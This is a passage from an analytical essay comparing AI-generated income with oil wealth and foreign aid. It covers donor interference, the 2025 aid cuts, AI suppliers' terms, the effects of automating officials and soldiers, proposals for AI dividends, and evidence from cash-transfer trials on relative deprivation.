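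Bermeo claims only that democratic donors can avoid obstructing democracy when they want to, not that aid creates it, and other donors may not want to. According to *Aid is not oil*, Bermeo's Brookings summary for policymakers, aid from authoritarian donors was associated with less democratisation between 1992 and 2007. Cottiero and Schneider (2025), in *International Financial Institutions and the Promotion of Autocratic Resilience*, studied 20 international lenders with mostly authoritarian members. These lenders sent more money to authoritarian governments that faced a threat such as a coup or a democracy movement. Lenders with mostly democratic members showed no such consistent pattern.

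### How donors can weaken the governments they help

Even well-meaning donors can do harm if there are enough of them. *Foreign Aid, Institutions, and Governance in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Bräutigam and Knack, 2004) describes one country where a study advised cutting the number of aid projects from 800 to 300 or 400, but three years later there were 2,000. Senior officials in Ghana each spent up to 44 weeks a year dealing with donors' supervision visits. One project in Kenya hired seven economists away from the civil service by offering at least $3,000 a month, when the government paid about $250.

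Donors can also replace citizens as the people a government has to satisfy. In Tanzania, 70% of donor funding did not appear in the 1996–97 budget, so voters could not have tracked it. Bräutigam and Knack quote a World Bank study of Zambia that found ministries became passive once they understood "that donors mean to set policy".

A study of aid to 32 African countries from 1982 to 1997 used an 18-point index of corruption, the rule of law and the quality of the bureaucracy. Extra aid worth 12% of national income lowered a country's score by about one point. Each extra percentage point of aid was also associated with about a third of a percentage point less tax. The tax result covers only 24 countries, and the data for one of them, Sudan, start with an implausible tax take of 81% of GDP.

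*The curse of aid* (Djankov, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, 2005) reached a harsher conclusion, using data from 108 countries between 1960 and 1999. A country that received more aid over five years than three-quarters of the sample lost between 0.6 and one point on a 10-point index of democracy. The version published in 2008 gives a range of 0.5 to almost one point. The same analysis for oil found a loss of only 0.02 points, so Djankov and colleagues called aid "a bigger curse than oil".

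That comparison exaggerates the difference, because few aid recipients have much oil. A fairer comparison is how much of each would turn an average recipient into a complete autocracy over the whole period. By their estimates, it would take aid worth 1.9% of GDP or oil worth 12.2%.

These results conflict with Bermeo's less than they seem to. Three of the four decades that Djankov and colleagues studied fell within the Cold War, when Bermeo also finds harm. Bräutigam and Knack found a significant effect on governance before 1990 but not afterwards, though they could not show that the effect differed between the two periods. Djankov and colleagues also estimated the effect of aid partly from donors' strategic interests, for example in Egypt and Central America. This avoids confusing the effects of aid with its causes, but it gives weight to the kind of recipient from which donors were least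 likely to demand good government.

Bermeo could not obtain the files needed to rerun that study, but reran others. Kevin Morrison had found that aid and income from state-owned companies both made a change of regime less likely. When Bermeo split Morrison's data by period, aid had a significant effect only before 1989, and company income only after 1991. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith also grouped aid with oil, but the separate estimate for aid in their study was close to zero.

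On balance, the evidence suggests that the donor's aims mattered more than the fact that the money was aid. Bräutigam and Knack wanted donors to choose recipients more carefully and deliver the money in ways that strengthened local institutions, but they did not think Africa needed less aid.

### When the donor leaves

A donor can also stop giving. In early 2025 the Trump administration cancelled about 83% of the US Agency for International Development's (USAID) awards, abruptly cutting around $13 billion of aid. *U.S. Foreign Assistance* (Kenny and Collinson, 2026) reports that nearly all of the agency's 10,000 staff lost their jobs, along with as many as 280,000 contractors. The United States has since resumed some spending.

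Other donors cut back too. OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) reports that aid fell by 23.3% in 2025, the largest yearly drop on record, and projects that it will fall another 6.9% in 2026. The United States accounted for 70% of the 2025 drop. Malawi and South Sudan each rely on outsiders for about 60% of their health spending. Between 2024 and 2026, the health aid they receive directly from donor governments is set to fall by 51% in Malawi and 42% in South Sudan. Center for Global Development's *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts* estimates that the fall in American spending may cause between 500,000 and a million deaths.

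The cuts also seem to have led to violence. Rohner, Sunde and colleagues (2026), in *Aiding peace or conflict?*, compared African regions that had received a lot of American aid with regions that had received none, before and after January 2025. They report in allAfrica's *Do Aid Cuts Fuel Violent Conflict in Africa?* (2026) that the risk of conflict rose 3.1 percentage points more in the heavily aided regions, a relative increase of 6.5%. Deaths from conflict rose about 9%. Harris Public Policy's *Sudden USAID cuts fueled rising conflict across Africa new study finds* puts the rise in conflict higher, at 12.3%.

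Their explanation is that people with fewer ways to earn a living have less to lose by fighting, while the old grievances remain. The increase was much smaller where local institutions were stronger. They found no evidence that Chinese aid projects reduced the effect.

The OECD attributes the cuts to pressures within the donor countries, such as tight budgets and the wish to spend more on defence, so better behaviour by the recipients would probably not have prevented them. A government that meets all its donor's terms can still lose its aid income because of an election in the donor country. Oil revenue can collapse too, but a new president in one buying country does not make all the buyers stop at once.

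### Whether an AI economy would have a donor

A government without a donor avoids the interference but also loses the checks. Nobody hires away its economists or cancels its income overnight, and nobody makes it put contracts out to tender. An oil state is in this position, but a country with AI income may not be, because somebody owns the AI systems and that owner is subject to some government.

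For most countries, the AI company and the government with power over it would both be foreign. A country that licensed its AI from abroad would depend on the company and on the government that could order the company to stop supplying it. Countries with their own leading AI companies, such as the United States, would have no outside donor, although the companies could still bargain with the government.

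Companies want revenue, so at present the people who use AI are mostly customers. Unlike aid recipients, customers have the power to take their money elsewhere. When OpenAI replaced an older model, GPT-4o, in ChatGPT in August 2025, users complained so loudly that the company restored it for paying customers within days, but it withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

This power would fade if people's only income came from money governments collected from AI companies. Suppose a company pays $100 in tax, the government gives the $100 to a citizen, and the citizen spends it on the company's services. The company gets its money back but has provided the services for nothing, so in economic terms it has become a donor. If it could escape the tax by leaving the country, it would lose $100 in sales but save both the $100 in tax and the cost of serving the citizen. It might stay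 because the law required it to, or because it wanted something else from the country, such as land or political favours.

### What terms the suppliers could set

AI companies already decide who may use their systems, and for what. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its models to companies with majority owners in China and certain other countries, wherever those companies operated. That month Microsoft cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft continued its other work for Israel.

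Microsoft's decision resembles a donor's attempt to give aid that a government cannot misuse. Misuse is harder to prevent with AI than with vaccines. A dictator cannot use a vaccine to track down opponents, but an AI system that marks homework may also be able to search intercepted messages. In Bermeo's terms, general-purpose AI is highly fungible. A company that runs the system on its own servers can refuse particular uses if it finds out about them. It has much less control over a model that a government downloads and runs itself.

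The governments of countries that supply AI have their own aims. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications, partly to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. That November the US Commerce Department allowed one company in Saudi Arabia and one in the United Arab Emirates to buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Those terms protect American interests but do not require either government to be more accountable to its people.

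Bermeo's model gives a reason to expect more deals like these. During the Cold War, donors wanted dictators' support enough to overlook how the dictators used the money. If the United States and China compete to supply the world's AI, each may hesitate to impose terms that could drive an important customer to its rival. Smaller countries, whose choice of supplier matters less, might face stricter terms. The comparison is speculative, but it suggests that suppliers would be least willing to set conditions where those conditions could do the most good.

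Companies and their own governments may also disagree. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using the models, and the department labelled the company a risk to its supply chain, which Anthropic challenged in court. A company can therefore check a government, somewhat as a donor can, but voters do not control the company, and the government can punish it or find a more willing supplier.

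### Whether they could cut off the supply

How quickly a supplier could withdraw AI depends on where the system runs. A company can immediately switch off a service on its own servers, and a country that had handed over its hospitals and tax offices to that service would have little time to replace it. A country with its own data centres could instead download an open-weight model, which the developer cannot recall, and run it until the chips failed or became too outdated, perhaps in three to seven years. For that country, a ban on new chips would work more like a gradual cut in aid than like the abrupt end of USAID.

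The supplier would also have to be willing to lose the business. The World Bank's threats failed because its staff needed to lend, and AI companies need sales to pay their enormous chip bills. Governments can block those sales, though at a cost to their own industry. In April 2025 the United States halted sales of one of Nvidia's chips to China by requiring a licence, but within months it allowed them again and arranged to take 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip, which is practical only for a country that has some alternative.

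Most countries lack China's alternatives, but they could keep open-weight models in reserve, buy from more than one supplier and insist on long notice before a service ends. They would also need people who still knew how to run essential services without the supplier. The aid cuts suggest that a second supplier is not enough by itself, since Chinese projects were already operating in Africa when American aid stopped.

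## What changes when machines replace the officials and soldiers who hand out the wealth

People have always handled oil revenue and aid. Ministers allocate the money, clerks pay it out, and soldiers protect the government that controls it. Any of them can steal some of it or steer it to friends, but they can also refuse to do what the ruler wants. If AI systems did these jobs, fewer people could take the money before it reached the public, but fewer could refuse the ruler's orders.

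### What officials do when oil money arrives

In his 1970 study of Iran, Hussein Mahdavy warned of the "temptations for a government bureaucracy to turn into a rentier class". Sigman, Harris and colleagues, in *Do Bureaucrats Contribute to the Resource Curse?*, collect cases that support his warning. As ruler of the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos seized control of the timber licensing agency and let only a hand-picked associate grant licences. Angola's leaders manage oil revenue through a parallel administration with close ties to the ruling party. In Saudi Arabia, oil money fragmented the bureaucracy, which made it easier for officials to use their posts for private gain.

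Marcos organised the abuse from the top, so his case is little evidence of whether oil money tempts ordinary officials. To test this, Sigman and colleagues surveyed 1,641 central government employees in Ghana's capital and 1,537 in Uganda's in 2017. Both countries had recently found oil, though only Ghana was producing it. The researchers randomly assigned the officials to three groups. The first read that government bodies would receive at least $500 million in extra oil revenue over the next few years, while tax revenue was unlikely to change. The second was given the same figure with no mention of oil, and the third read nothing.

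Everyone then rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- Overworked public servants should have the right to delay responding to taxpayers.
- Governments should have the right to spend more in districts that help them get elected.
- A public servant may divert government revenue to pay for a critically ill relative's medical care.

News of oil made officials in Ghana slightly more willing to keep taxpayers waiting, but it did not make officials in either country more tolerant of political spending or private use of public money. In Ghana, about 69% of those who read about oil strongly disagreed with the statement about keeping taxpayers waiting, compared with 74% of those who read nothing. The change was concentrated among officials with low salaries and no political connections, whose average rating rose by a third of a point. Sigman and colleagues suggest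 that these officials expected other people to profit from the oil and lost interest in serving the public. They came up with this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

The survey measured attitudes rather than behaviour, and it left out police, teachers and local officials. A short message about future revenue also cannot reproduce the effects of 20 years of oil money on a civil service. Still, the results fit the view that politicians cause the damage by pressuring officials who would otherwise behave decently. If so, replacing the clerks with software would stop some petty theft, but it would leave the politicians in place and remove the subordinates who disapproved of what they were doing.

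### Why Oman's rulers started to spend

Rulers also need officials and soldiers to stay in power. The best explanation of why Oman and Equatorial Guinea treated their people so differently, despite similar resource rents per person, centers on this need. By 2010 Oman's child mortality was less than a third of the Middle Eastern average, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still above the sub-Saharan average.

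Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, used British diplomatic records to find out why Oman's government changed course. Oil money alone did not cause the change. Sultan Said, who ruled when the revenue began to arrive, gave 75% of his 1968 budget to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He thought schools would breed rebels, and told British diplomats that Britain had lost India because it "educated the people".

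Rebels took up arms in Oman's southern region of Dhofar in 1965, partly because Omanis remained poor while the country earned more from oil. By 1968 they wanted to overthrow the government of the whole country, and a second group soon began organising in mainland cities. When that group attacked the armed forces in 1970, Qaboos and his British backers deposed his father, Sultan Said, because they believed only development could prevent a revolution.

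Government spending had more than doubled by 1971. The number of pupils rose from 750 to 10,000 in about six months, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Qaboos also spent more on the army, which had defeated the rebels by 1976. His government kept providing the services after the danger had passed.

Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers normally prefer to keep the money, and share it widely only if an organised movement threatens to take over the central government. Relying on force alone is risky because soldiers and police may change sides, or the fighting may spread. Oil money lets rulers pay for services such as hospitals instead, without taxing the elite or shrinking the army. Separatist movements do not have the same effect, since people who want their own country are hard to win over with better national services.

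On this account, Equatorial Guinea's president could keep the wealth within a small circle because no comparable movement forced him to share it. But the researchers reconstruct events only in Oman, so the contrast illustrates the theory more than it tests it. Oman was also unusual in having powerful British advisers who wanted development.

Their wider test compared oil-rich countries that faced such a movement with a weighted average of countries that did not. Over the 15 years after the threat began, secondary school enrolment was about 15 percentage points higher than in the weighted average, and access to healthcare and education became more equal. Countries with little oil showed no consistent improvement. The enrolment result comes from only nine oil-rich countries, and the effect appeared with left-wing movements but not with the few religious or fascist ones. Repression also increased,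 so rulers seem to have used welfare alongside force.

### What is left of the threat if armies need few people

Sultan Said lost power because people close to him acted against him. If machines had guarded his palace, he might have kept power, and Oman might have stayed poor for much longer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei warns that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers might refuse.

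A simple calculation shows why this matters for welfare. Suppose a ruler values staying in power at $5 billion and can end a rebellion by spending $500 million on schools and clinics. Sending in the army costs only $200 million, but there is a one-in-five chance that the soldiers will mutiny and overthrow him. In millions, the expected cost of force is

200 + 0.2 × 5,000 = 1,200,

so he builds the schools. If drones reduce the chance of losing power to one in a hundred, the expected cost falls to 250 and force becomes the cheaper choice. The rebels are as angry as before, but their anger no longer buys them anything.

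Automation could also help a ruler find opponents before they organise. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that dictators provide welfare to everyone partly because they cannot tell committed opponents from people who are merely dissatisfied. Welfare won't win over the committed opponents, but it may persuade everyone else not to join them. Once surveillance identifies the few who would lead a revolt, arresting them is cheaper than providing welfare to everyone.

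China provided a test because its police introduced a digital surveillance system, the Golden Shield Project, in different places at different times. About 40 prefectures had completed the first phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Counties in the early group then spent 4% to 12% more on public security than they otherwise would have. Their welfare spending still grew, but by about 31 million yuan less per county. In a later phase, counties that tried out networks of street cameras arrested about 0.1 more political activists a year, a large increase given that the average county had only 0.13 political prisoners a year.

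Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships that do not depend on rents. Rulers with plenty of oil or AI income have less need to choose between cameras and clinics because they could pay for both, much as Qaboos paid for both soldiers and schools. The Chinese results therefore suggest the direction of surveillance's effect on such a ruler, but not its size.

Theorists also disagree about whether surveillance always helps the government. The model in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021) suggests that new technology may strengthen authoritarian control even though it also helps citizens organise. Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent* finds that surveillance can create fear but can also stimulate dissent by giving citizens an opportunity to coordinate. Even a coordinated crowd still needs some way to hurt the government, though in the past it could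 hope that the soldiers would not shoot.

Existing welfare programmes may outlast the threats that produced them. Eibl and Hertog note that cutting a programme gives the opposition a cause to rally around, which helps explain why Oman kept its services. Pensions and public hospitals that already exist when a country automates its police would start with this protection, but it would weaken over time if the government no longer had much to fear from an angry opposition.

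Lawmakers could try to give the machines a soldier's power to refuse orders. Amodei proposes that autonomous weapons, and the systems that direct them, should have to respond to court orders and legislation. A drone that stopped when a judge told it to would be a more dependable check than a frightened conscript. But a government that could alter the software could remove the check without persuading thousands of soldiers to obey.

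### Whether automatic payments would reduce theft

The hopeful case for automation is that less money is lost when fewer officials handle it. If $100 goes through five offices and each keeps 5% of what it receives, the citizen gets about $77. If software sends the money straight from the treasury to the citizen's account, none of those offices can take a share. A payment that follows a published rule also gives local politicians less chance to favour supporters, and no official can demand a bribe to approve it.

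Economists made a similar case for paying oil revenue directly to citizens before anyone proposed an AI dividend. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds that distributing a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict but distributing a small share can trigger it. Payments to individuals prevented conflict more effectively than payments to local governments, although payments to local governments allowed people to consume more. A small AI dividend might therefore carry a greater risk of conflict than a large one.

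Somebody in power has to agree to give up the money. Brookings' *Even a corrupt government may transfer resource revenues to citizens* examines why elites who benefit from resource rents would do so. In Oman, they did it because they feared losing everything. If machines removed that fear, they would also remove a reason to set up honest payments. A country would therefore have a better chance of a fair system if it automated its payments while its rulers still depended on people than if it automated its army first.

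Sceptics reply that automation replaces thousands of officials with whoever controls the software, so there is still an intermediary. Suppose a minister wants to stop payments to 10,000 families whose members joined a protest. In an office with 5,000 clerks, many people would have to know about the order, and some might leak it, delay it or refuse to carry it out. If the office were automated, one administrator could stop the payments in a minute by uploading a list of names.

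Theft could become rarer but larger for the same reason. A dishonest administrator can alter every account, not just the files on one clerk's desk. But software can record every change more reliably than clerks can, and auditors outside the government could detect both kinds of abuse if they received their own copy of the record. They would still need a court or parliament with the power to reverse the abuse.

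### Who would stand between AI income and the citizen

In 2026, politicians and AI companies proposed several ways to share AI income. The proposals differ in who could interfere with a payment and in what people could do if they did not receive one.

| Design | Who stands in between | What a recipient could do |
|---|---|---|
| Public fund that owns AI shares | Seven commissioners and Congress | Vote, or sue under any payment law Congress passes |
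| Tax paid into the budget | Congress, the tax office and a benefits agency | Appeal, if the law makes the payment a right |
| Account in each person's name | The account manager and whoever decides who qualifies | Sue as the owner |
| Computing power | The operator of the data centre | Enforce a contract, or change supplier if possible |

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in June 2026. It would require companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue to issue new shares to the government until it owned half of each company. Fortune (2026) reports that about seven in ten Americans supported the idea in a survey that month, but Roll Call (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress.

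Seven commissioners would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint them with the Senate's consent, from lists that the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House submit. No more than four could belong to the same party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commissioners would also place directors on company boards to promote goals such as worker welfare and public safety. Nobody could challenge a board's action for putting those goals ahead of profit.

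Critics see the commission as a powerful new intermediary. It would have "sweeping influence" over the industry and the wider economy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy*. The American Action Forum worries that government directors with the same goals would sit on the boards of rival companies. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, but the group doubts that anyone could enforce this. But the commission would have to publish its votes at least quarterly, so the public could see how it used its power.

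Congress, not the commissioners, would decide what citizens received. Under the bill, 5% of the fund's value is "authorized to be appropriated" each year, so Congress may spend the money but does not have to. Congress would also decide how to divide the money between direct payments and services such as healthcare and housing. The bill gives nobody a right to a particular sum and creates no way to appeal. These terms are weaker than those Sanders's Senate office announced in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, which said that the bill would "guarantee" shared benefits and that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone more than $1,000.

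The fund might also lack the cash to make the promised payments. Cameron (2026) points out in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that technology companies pay small dividends because they reinvest their profits, and that the promised 5% is about ten times the usual rate. At the usual rate, a $7 trillion fund would receive about $35 billion a year, or roughly $100 per American. The government could sell shares to pay more, but it would then lose the votes that were supposed to give the public control. It could instead use its votes to demand higher dividends, which would leave the companies less to invest.

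Amodei suggests that if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, taxes on the relevant companies or a higher tax on capital gains could finance a basic income. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's own framework reserves such measures for unemployment above historic highs. A tax would not require a commission with seats on company boards. The revenue would enter the ordinary budget, where legislators could raise the payment, cut it or spend the money on something else.

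A person's protection would depend on how legislators wrote the law. If it entitled every adult to a fixed amount, someone who received nothing could appeal to the agency and then to a court, as people already do over state pensions. If it let officials judge who deserved help, an appeal would be harder to win. Either way, courts could only enforce the law as it stood, and a later legislature could change it for everyone.

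OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggests ways to share the gains from AI, including a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth, even people with no investments. Anthropic's framework, as described by The Decoder, would give each person an individual capital account at birth. Such an account could give its owner a stronger legal position than a yearly grant, because a government that wanted the money back would have to take a particular person's property. People might also defend the account more fiercely, if the Ugandan experiments on a sense of ownership are a guide.

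Someone would still have to decide who counted as a citizen and choose the account's investments. An official who wrongly left a newborn off the register could deprive the child of decades of investment growth, and the child would be too young to complain for years. The law could also let the government freeze accounts, and the owner of a frozen account would then have a strong claim but no money until a court heard it.

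A government could instead give people computing power, which they could use or rent out. This resembles Drago and Laine's hope that everyone will eventually have AI systems acting for them. The gift would be less secure than money, which people can spend in any shop, because computing power is useful only while a data centre's operator honours their claim to it. Its value would also rise and fall with the price of renting chips.

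### Keeping people where refusal matters

Governments could use software to send payments and keep people in charge of decisions to withhold them. Clerks add little to the sending of payments, and their involvement creates opportunities for theft. For example, the system could pay everyone on the register by default, and stop a payment only after a named official had requested the stop and a judge had heard the recipient. Mistakes would then tend to be overpayments, which cost the public money but do not leave anyone hungry.

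The arrangement would be slower than full automation and would need enough judges to hear the cases. The delay would protect recipients, because a minister who wanted to punish 10,000 families would need 10,000 hearings and the cooperation of many people who could refuse.

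## What changes when everyone receives it and no richer society remains

Kuwait grew rich on oil while most of the world still worked for a living, and Malawi receives aid from countries where most people still do. In both cases, a more productive outside world has influenced what the windfall did. Recipients have been able to judge their own lives against those of people elsewhere, get skills and goods they lacked from abroad, and see what a society can build without a windfall. Some of those who wanted to leave have been able to emigrate. If AI provided for everyone on Earth, there would be no such outside world. Losing it would do harm in some ways and might do good in others.

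### Skills, a way out and an example to follow

Kuwaiti citizens can leave much of their country's work to migrants because other countries raised and trained those migrants. If every country received a windfall, machines could take over the migrants' work, so citizens would not have to return to it. A universal windfall would therefore be about as safe as a local one on ordinary days, but it would be more dangerous in an emergency because there would be no skilled foreigners to call on. If a Gulf state's desalination plant breaks down today and no citizen can repair it, the government can fly in engineers from Germany. If every country had left such repairs to machines for 40 years, Germany would have no engineers to send, and a fault in the machines themselves could leave everyone without water.

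People who dislike life in a rentier state can also move abroad. This sometimes gives them leverage, since a government that needs its doctors may treat them better to keep them from leaving. AI that did the doctors' work would remove that leverage even if richer countries remained. Dissidents could still escape, because they need a country with freer courts, not necessarily a richer one. A world of equally rich countries could offer that as long as governments differed and borders stayed open.

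Emigration also affects those who stay behind. Stark and Budzinski (2019), in *Repercussions of Negatively Selective Migration for the Behavior of Nonmigrants*, model how one villager's departure changes how hard the others work, assuming people dislike having a lower income than those around them. If the poorest villager left, for example, the next poorest might work harder to avoid being at the bottom. If no country were richer, fewer people would leave and countries would keep more of their doctors and teachers, but the benefit would be small once machines could do the same jobs.

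The clearest loss would be a working example of an economy run by people. Oil states that want to build other industries can study Japan and South Korea, and can hire people who helped build industries there. If no country ran on human work, a young person could read about how people used to run hospitals but would have nowhere to learn to do it. A community that chose to keep doing its own work would preserve the knowledge, even if it were poorer than its neighbours. But people tend to copy those who live better than they do, so few might follow it.

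### How people felt when their neighbours received money

Being poorer than other people may hurt in itself, and a windfall for everyone would avoid some of that hurt. The closest evidence comes from rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly gives poor households cash without conditions.

In an early trial, a lottery decided which poor households in a village received a large payment, a small one or nothing. Haushofer, Reisinger and Shapiro reported in 2015 that the households that received nothing became less satisfied with their lives the more their neighbours received. Only life satisfaction clearly fell, and most of the effects faded with time. But the estimated harm to neighbours was larger than the benefit to recipients. In the World Bank's *The unbearable subjectiveness of wellbeing*, the economist Berk Özler therefore wrote that the payments might have left the eligible households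 in a village no happier on average.

Özler had seen something similar in Malawi, where a trial offered cash to only some of the eligible teenage girls in an area. Eligible girls in neighbouring households became more distressed, while recipients' siblings felt better. Both effects disappeared soon after the payments stopped.

The payments in Kenya may have left recipients' neighbours poorer as well as less content. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) discusses a follow-up three years later, in which recipients consumed $235 worth of goods a month, neighbours who had received nothing consumed $188, and households in villages without any recipients consumed $217. Recipients therefore consumed $47 more than their neighbours but only $18 more than people in other villages. However, the groups may have differed for other reasons.

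A much larger trial gave a different answer. Haushofer, Miguel and colleagues (2018), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers in Kenya*, chose 328 of 653 villages at random. GiveDirectly then paid about $1,000 to every household in those villages that lived under a thatched roof, roughly a third of the total. This was about three-quarters of what such a household spent in a year. Ten months after the last payment, wellbeing had risen by 0.09 standard deviations among recipients and by 0.11 among their neighbours who had received nothing. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ, so both gains were small.)

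The final results were less striking. Egger and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, found no significant change in the wellbeing of households that had received nothing. Their annual spending rose by about 13%, as much as recipients' spending did. Recipients spent most of their money locally, and local businesses paid more in wages. Prices rose by less than 1% on average.

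Neighbours may have fared better in the second trial because they gained financially, because the rule that excluded them was easier to accept, or both. In the first trial, a family could lose a lottery to an equally poor family next door. In the second, every poor household in a chosen village received the money, and those left out were better off to begin with. Neither trial can separate these explanations.

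Studies elsewhere also show little sign of lasting harm. In Rwanda, *Cash versus Kind* (2021) found no consistent effect on wealthier or smaller households ineligible for the cash, though its test could have missed a modest effect. *Cash transfers*, a meta-analysis of 37 studies, found no significant evidence that payments harmed people who did not receive them, but called for more research.

A universal windfall would therefore prevent less unhappiness than the first Kenyan trial suggested. The neighbours' financial gains are also a poor guide to an AI economy because they depended on businesses that employed people, as did the restaurant jobs in Alaska.

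### Payments to everyone and payments to the poor

Universal payments might also avoid stigma, because a payment to every adult does not identify anyone as poor. IZA World of Labor's *Relative deprivation and individual well-being* warns that redistribution aimed at people who feel deprived may draw attention to their low status. In the second Kenyan trial, everyone could see who met the thatched-roof rule, and Haushofer and colleagues report that the rule became well known in the area.

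But targeted payments do not always lower people's standing. Haushofer, Shapiro and Thomas describe Caren, a young Kenyan woman who received $1,500 from GiveDirectly in 2011. Caren and her husband moved out of her mother-in-law's house into one with a tin roof, and Caren began to work outside the home. Her mother-in-law came to respect her more. One recipient's story cannot show how common this is, but it suggests that what people can do with a payment may affect their reputation more than having needed it does.

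Part of the benefit of a cash transfer may come from being selected. Orkin and Ridley note in *Psychology and Cash Transfers* that cash seems to improve people's mood somewhat, whatever the size of the payment, perhaps because recipients believe that someone chose them for a reason. They could not believe this if everyone received the payment.

GiveDirectly now often pays all or nearly all the households in a village. This removes the jealousy between neighbours, but people in the next village may still receive nothing.

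### Whom people would compare themselves with

Equal payments would not make people equally rich. If everyone received $60,000 a year from AI, the owners of AI companies and land could still receive millions, so each country would still have a group richer than everyone else.

People can also feel behind when no money is at stake. *The relative income effect* (2020) describes an online experiment that measured people's happiness before and after they learned how many points they and another person would receive. Some points were worth money and others were worthless. In the discussion-paper version, Ifcher and colleagues report that people disliked having fewer points than the other person, and disliked it just as much when the points were worthless. They found no evidence that people enjoyed having more. If this holds outside the experiment, narrowing income gaps would remove some unhappiness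 without making those on top much less happy, but people could still feel behind in looks, followers or skill at chess.

Such comparisons may matter more as people grow richer. *Who cares about relative deprivation?* (2010) found that most people in Malawi were not mainly concerned about being worse off than others, but the comparatively well off were. People worried about their next meal have less attention to spare for what their neighbours own.

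If satisfaction depended only on a person's income rank, a windfall that doubled every income would leave everyone as satisfied as before. IZA World of Labor considers relative deprivation a plausible reason why average happiness has stayed flat, or even fallen, while incomes rose sharply. But rank cannot be the whole explanation. A study of 838,151 people in 158 countries, covered in PsyPost's *Living among the affluent is both a boon and a bane*, found that people in richer countries rated their lives more highly, even after accounting for their own incomes. They also reported more negative feelings, such as anxiety. Money may explain only part of the higher ratings, because richer countries often have better hospitals and safer streets too.

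People could instead compare their lives with the past. An adult who remembers doing a dull job for low pay may enjoy AI income for years, but a child born after the change will have no such memory. Even for people who remember being poorer, the effect of a windfall seems to wear off. Orkin and Ridley cite an estimate that doubling a household's income through cash payments improves wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations in the first year, and by about 0.02 less each year after that. At that rate the benefit would vanish in ten years. Much of the decline may occur because people use up the money, and an income that kept coming would not run out.

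People who compared themselves with AI would be comparing skills. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, recalls a friend who used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to improve a computer-assisted speedrun of the video game Pokémon Blue. The friend had never attempted a speedrun of the game, but had a new world record after a couple of days of prompting. Zhou also recalls writing that, partly because of AI, Zhou's own artistic skills would always remain minimal. An oil state's citizens who felt behind rich foreigners could study abroad and catch up, but nobody could catch up with an AI system that was better at everything and still improving. People might stop treating AI as a rival, just as runners don't race against cars, but runners still have human competitors and an audience that cares who wins.

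### Why a mistake made everywhere is harder to correct

Suppose AI tutors help children find correct answers but leave them worse at judging whether an argument is sound. If only one country used the tutors, parents could see that children in neighboring countries judged arguments better, and schools could recruit teachers from those countries. If every country adopted the tutors within two years, people might blame the decline on something else or never notice it. Economists would have no comparison group, and nobody could visit a country that still taught children without the tutors.

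When the effects of cash spread beyond the people who receive it, comparing recipients with non-recipients can fail to detect them. In the second Kenyan trial, business revenue rose by 65% in villages that received cash and 48% in villages that did not, because money crossed village boundaries. Egger and colleagues found no measurable difference in revenue when they compared the two groups directly, and that comparison alone would have suggested that the cash had done nothing for business. They could detect the increases only because some areas had received more cash than others. Their colleagues acknowledged a similar limitation in an earlier note on prices, where they compared markets with each other and so would not have detected a rise that affected every market equally.

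People could still compare the present with the past, for example by giving today's pupils an exam from 2020. This would reveal a decline only in abilities that were tested then, not in those everyone took for granted, such as settling a dispute without asking an AI to decide it.

Reversing the mistake would be harder still. Schools would need teachers who remembered the old methods, and the only country to give up AI tutors might worry about falling behind. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025) repeats the warning in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could irreversibly lose their influence over society. It adds that societies overloaded with information and moral demands may be less able to deal with long-term problems. Since the problem would affect every country, every government would at least have a reason to look for a solution, and AI systems could help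 if people asked the right question.

Governments could reduce the risk by adopting AI systems at different times or by choosing different ones. This variety would reduce it as well as a richer neighbour would, but it would have to last a long time because some harms may take a generation to appear. According to Orkin and Ridley, few studies of cash payments measure wellbeing for more than five years, although a study due by 2030 will report on monthly payments that last twelve years.

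### Whether people would need one another less

A universal windfall from machines could also weaken the ties between people. *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence* argues that AI's most significant effects will come from tools that serve human interests "too well", and predicts that they will erode people's dependence on each other. Its author calls this a speculative story.

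Oil wealth never ended people's dependence on one another. A Kuwaiti who does not work still relies on migrants, officials and foreign farmers, who all want something in return. Littlejohn points out in *People-Saving Devices* that even a "self-made man" benefits every day from things that other people provide and that he could not make for himself. If machines provided all these things, his relationships with those people would lose their practical purpose. A farmer whose machines bring in the harvest no longer needs his neighbour's help, so he has one less reason to settle a quarrel between them and can let it continue for years.

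This could have political as well as personal effects. People who have never had to rely on strangers may find it harder to organise with them against a government that mistreats everyone. If so, the loss of mutual need would add to the loss of accountability that critics of oil wealth fear.

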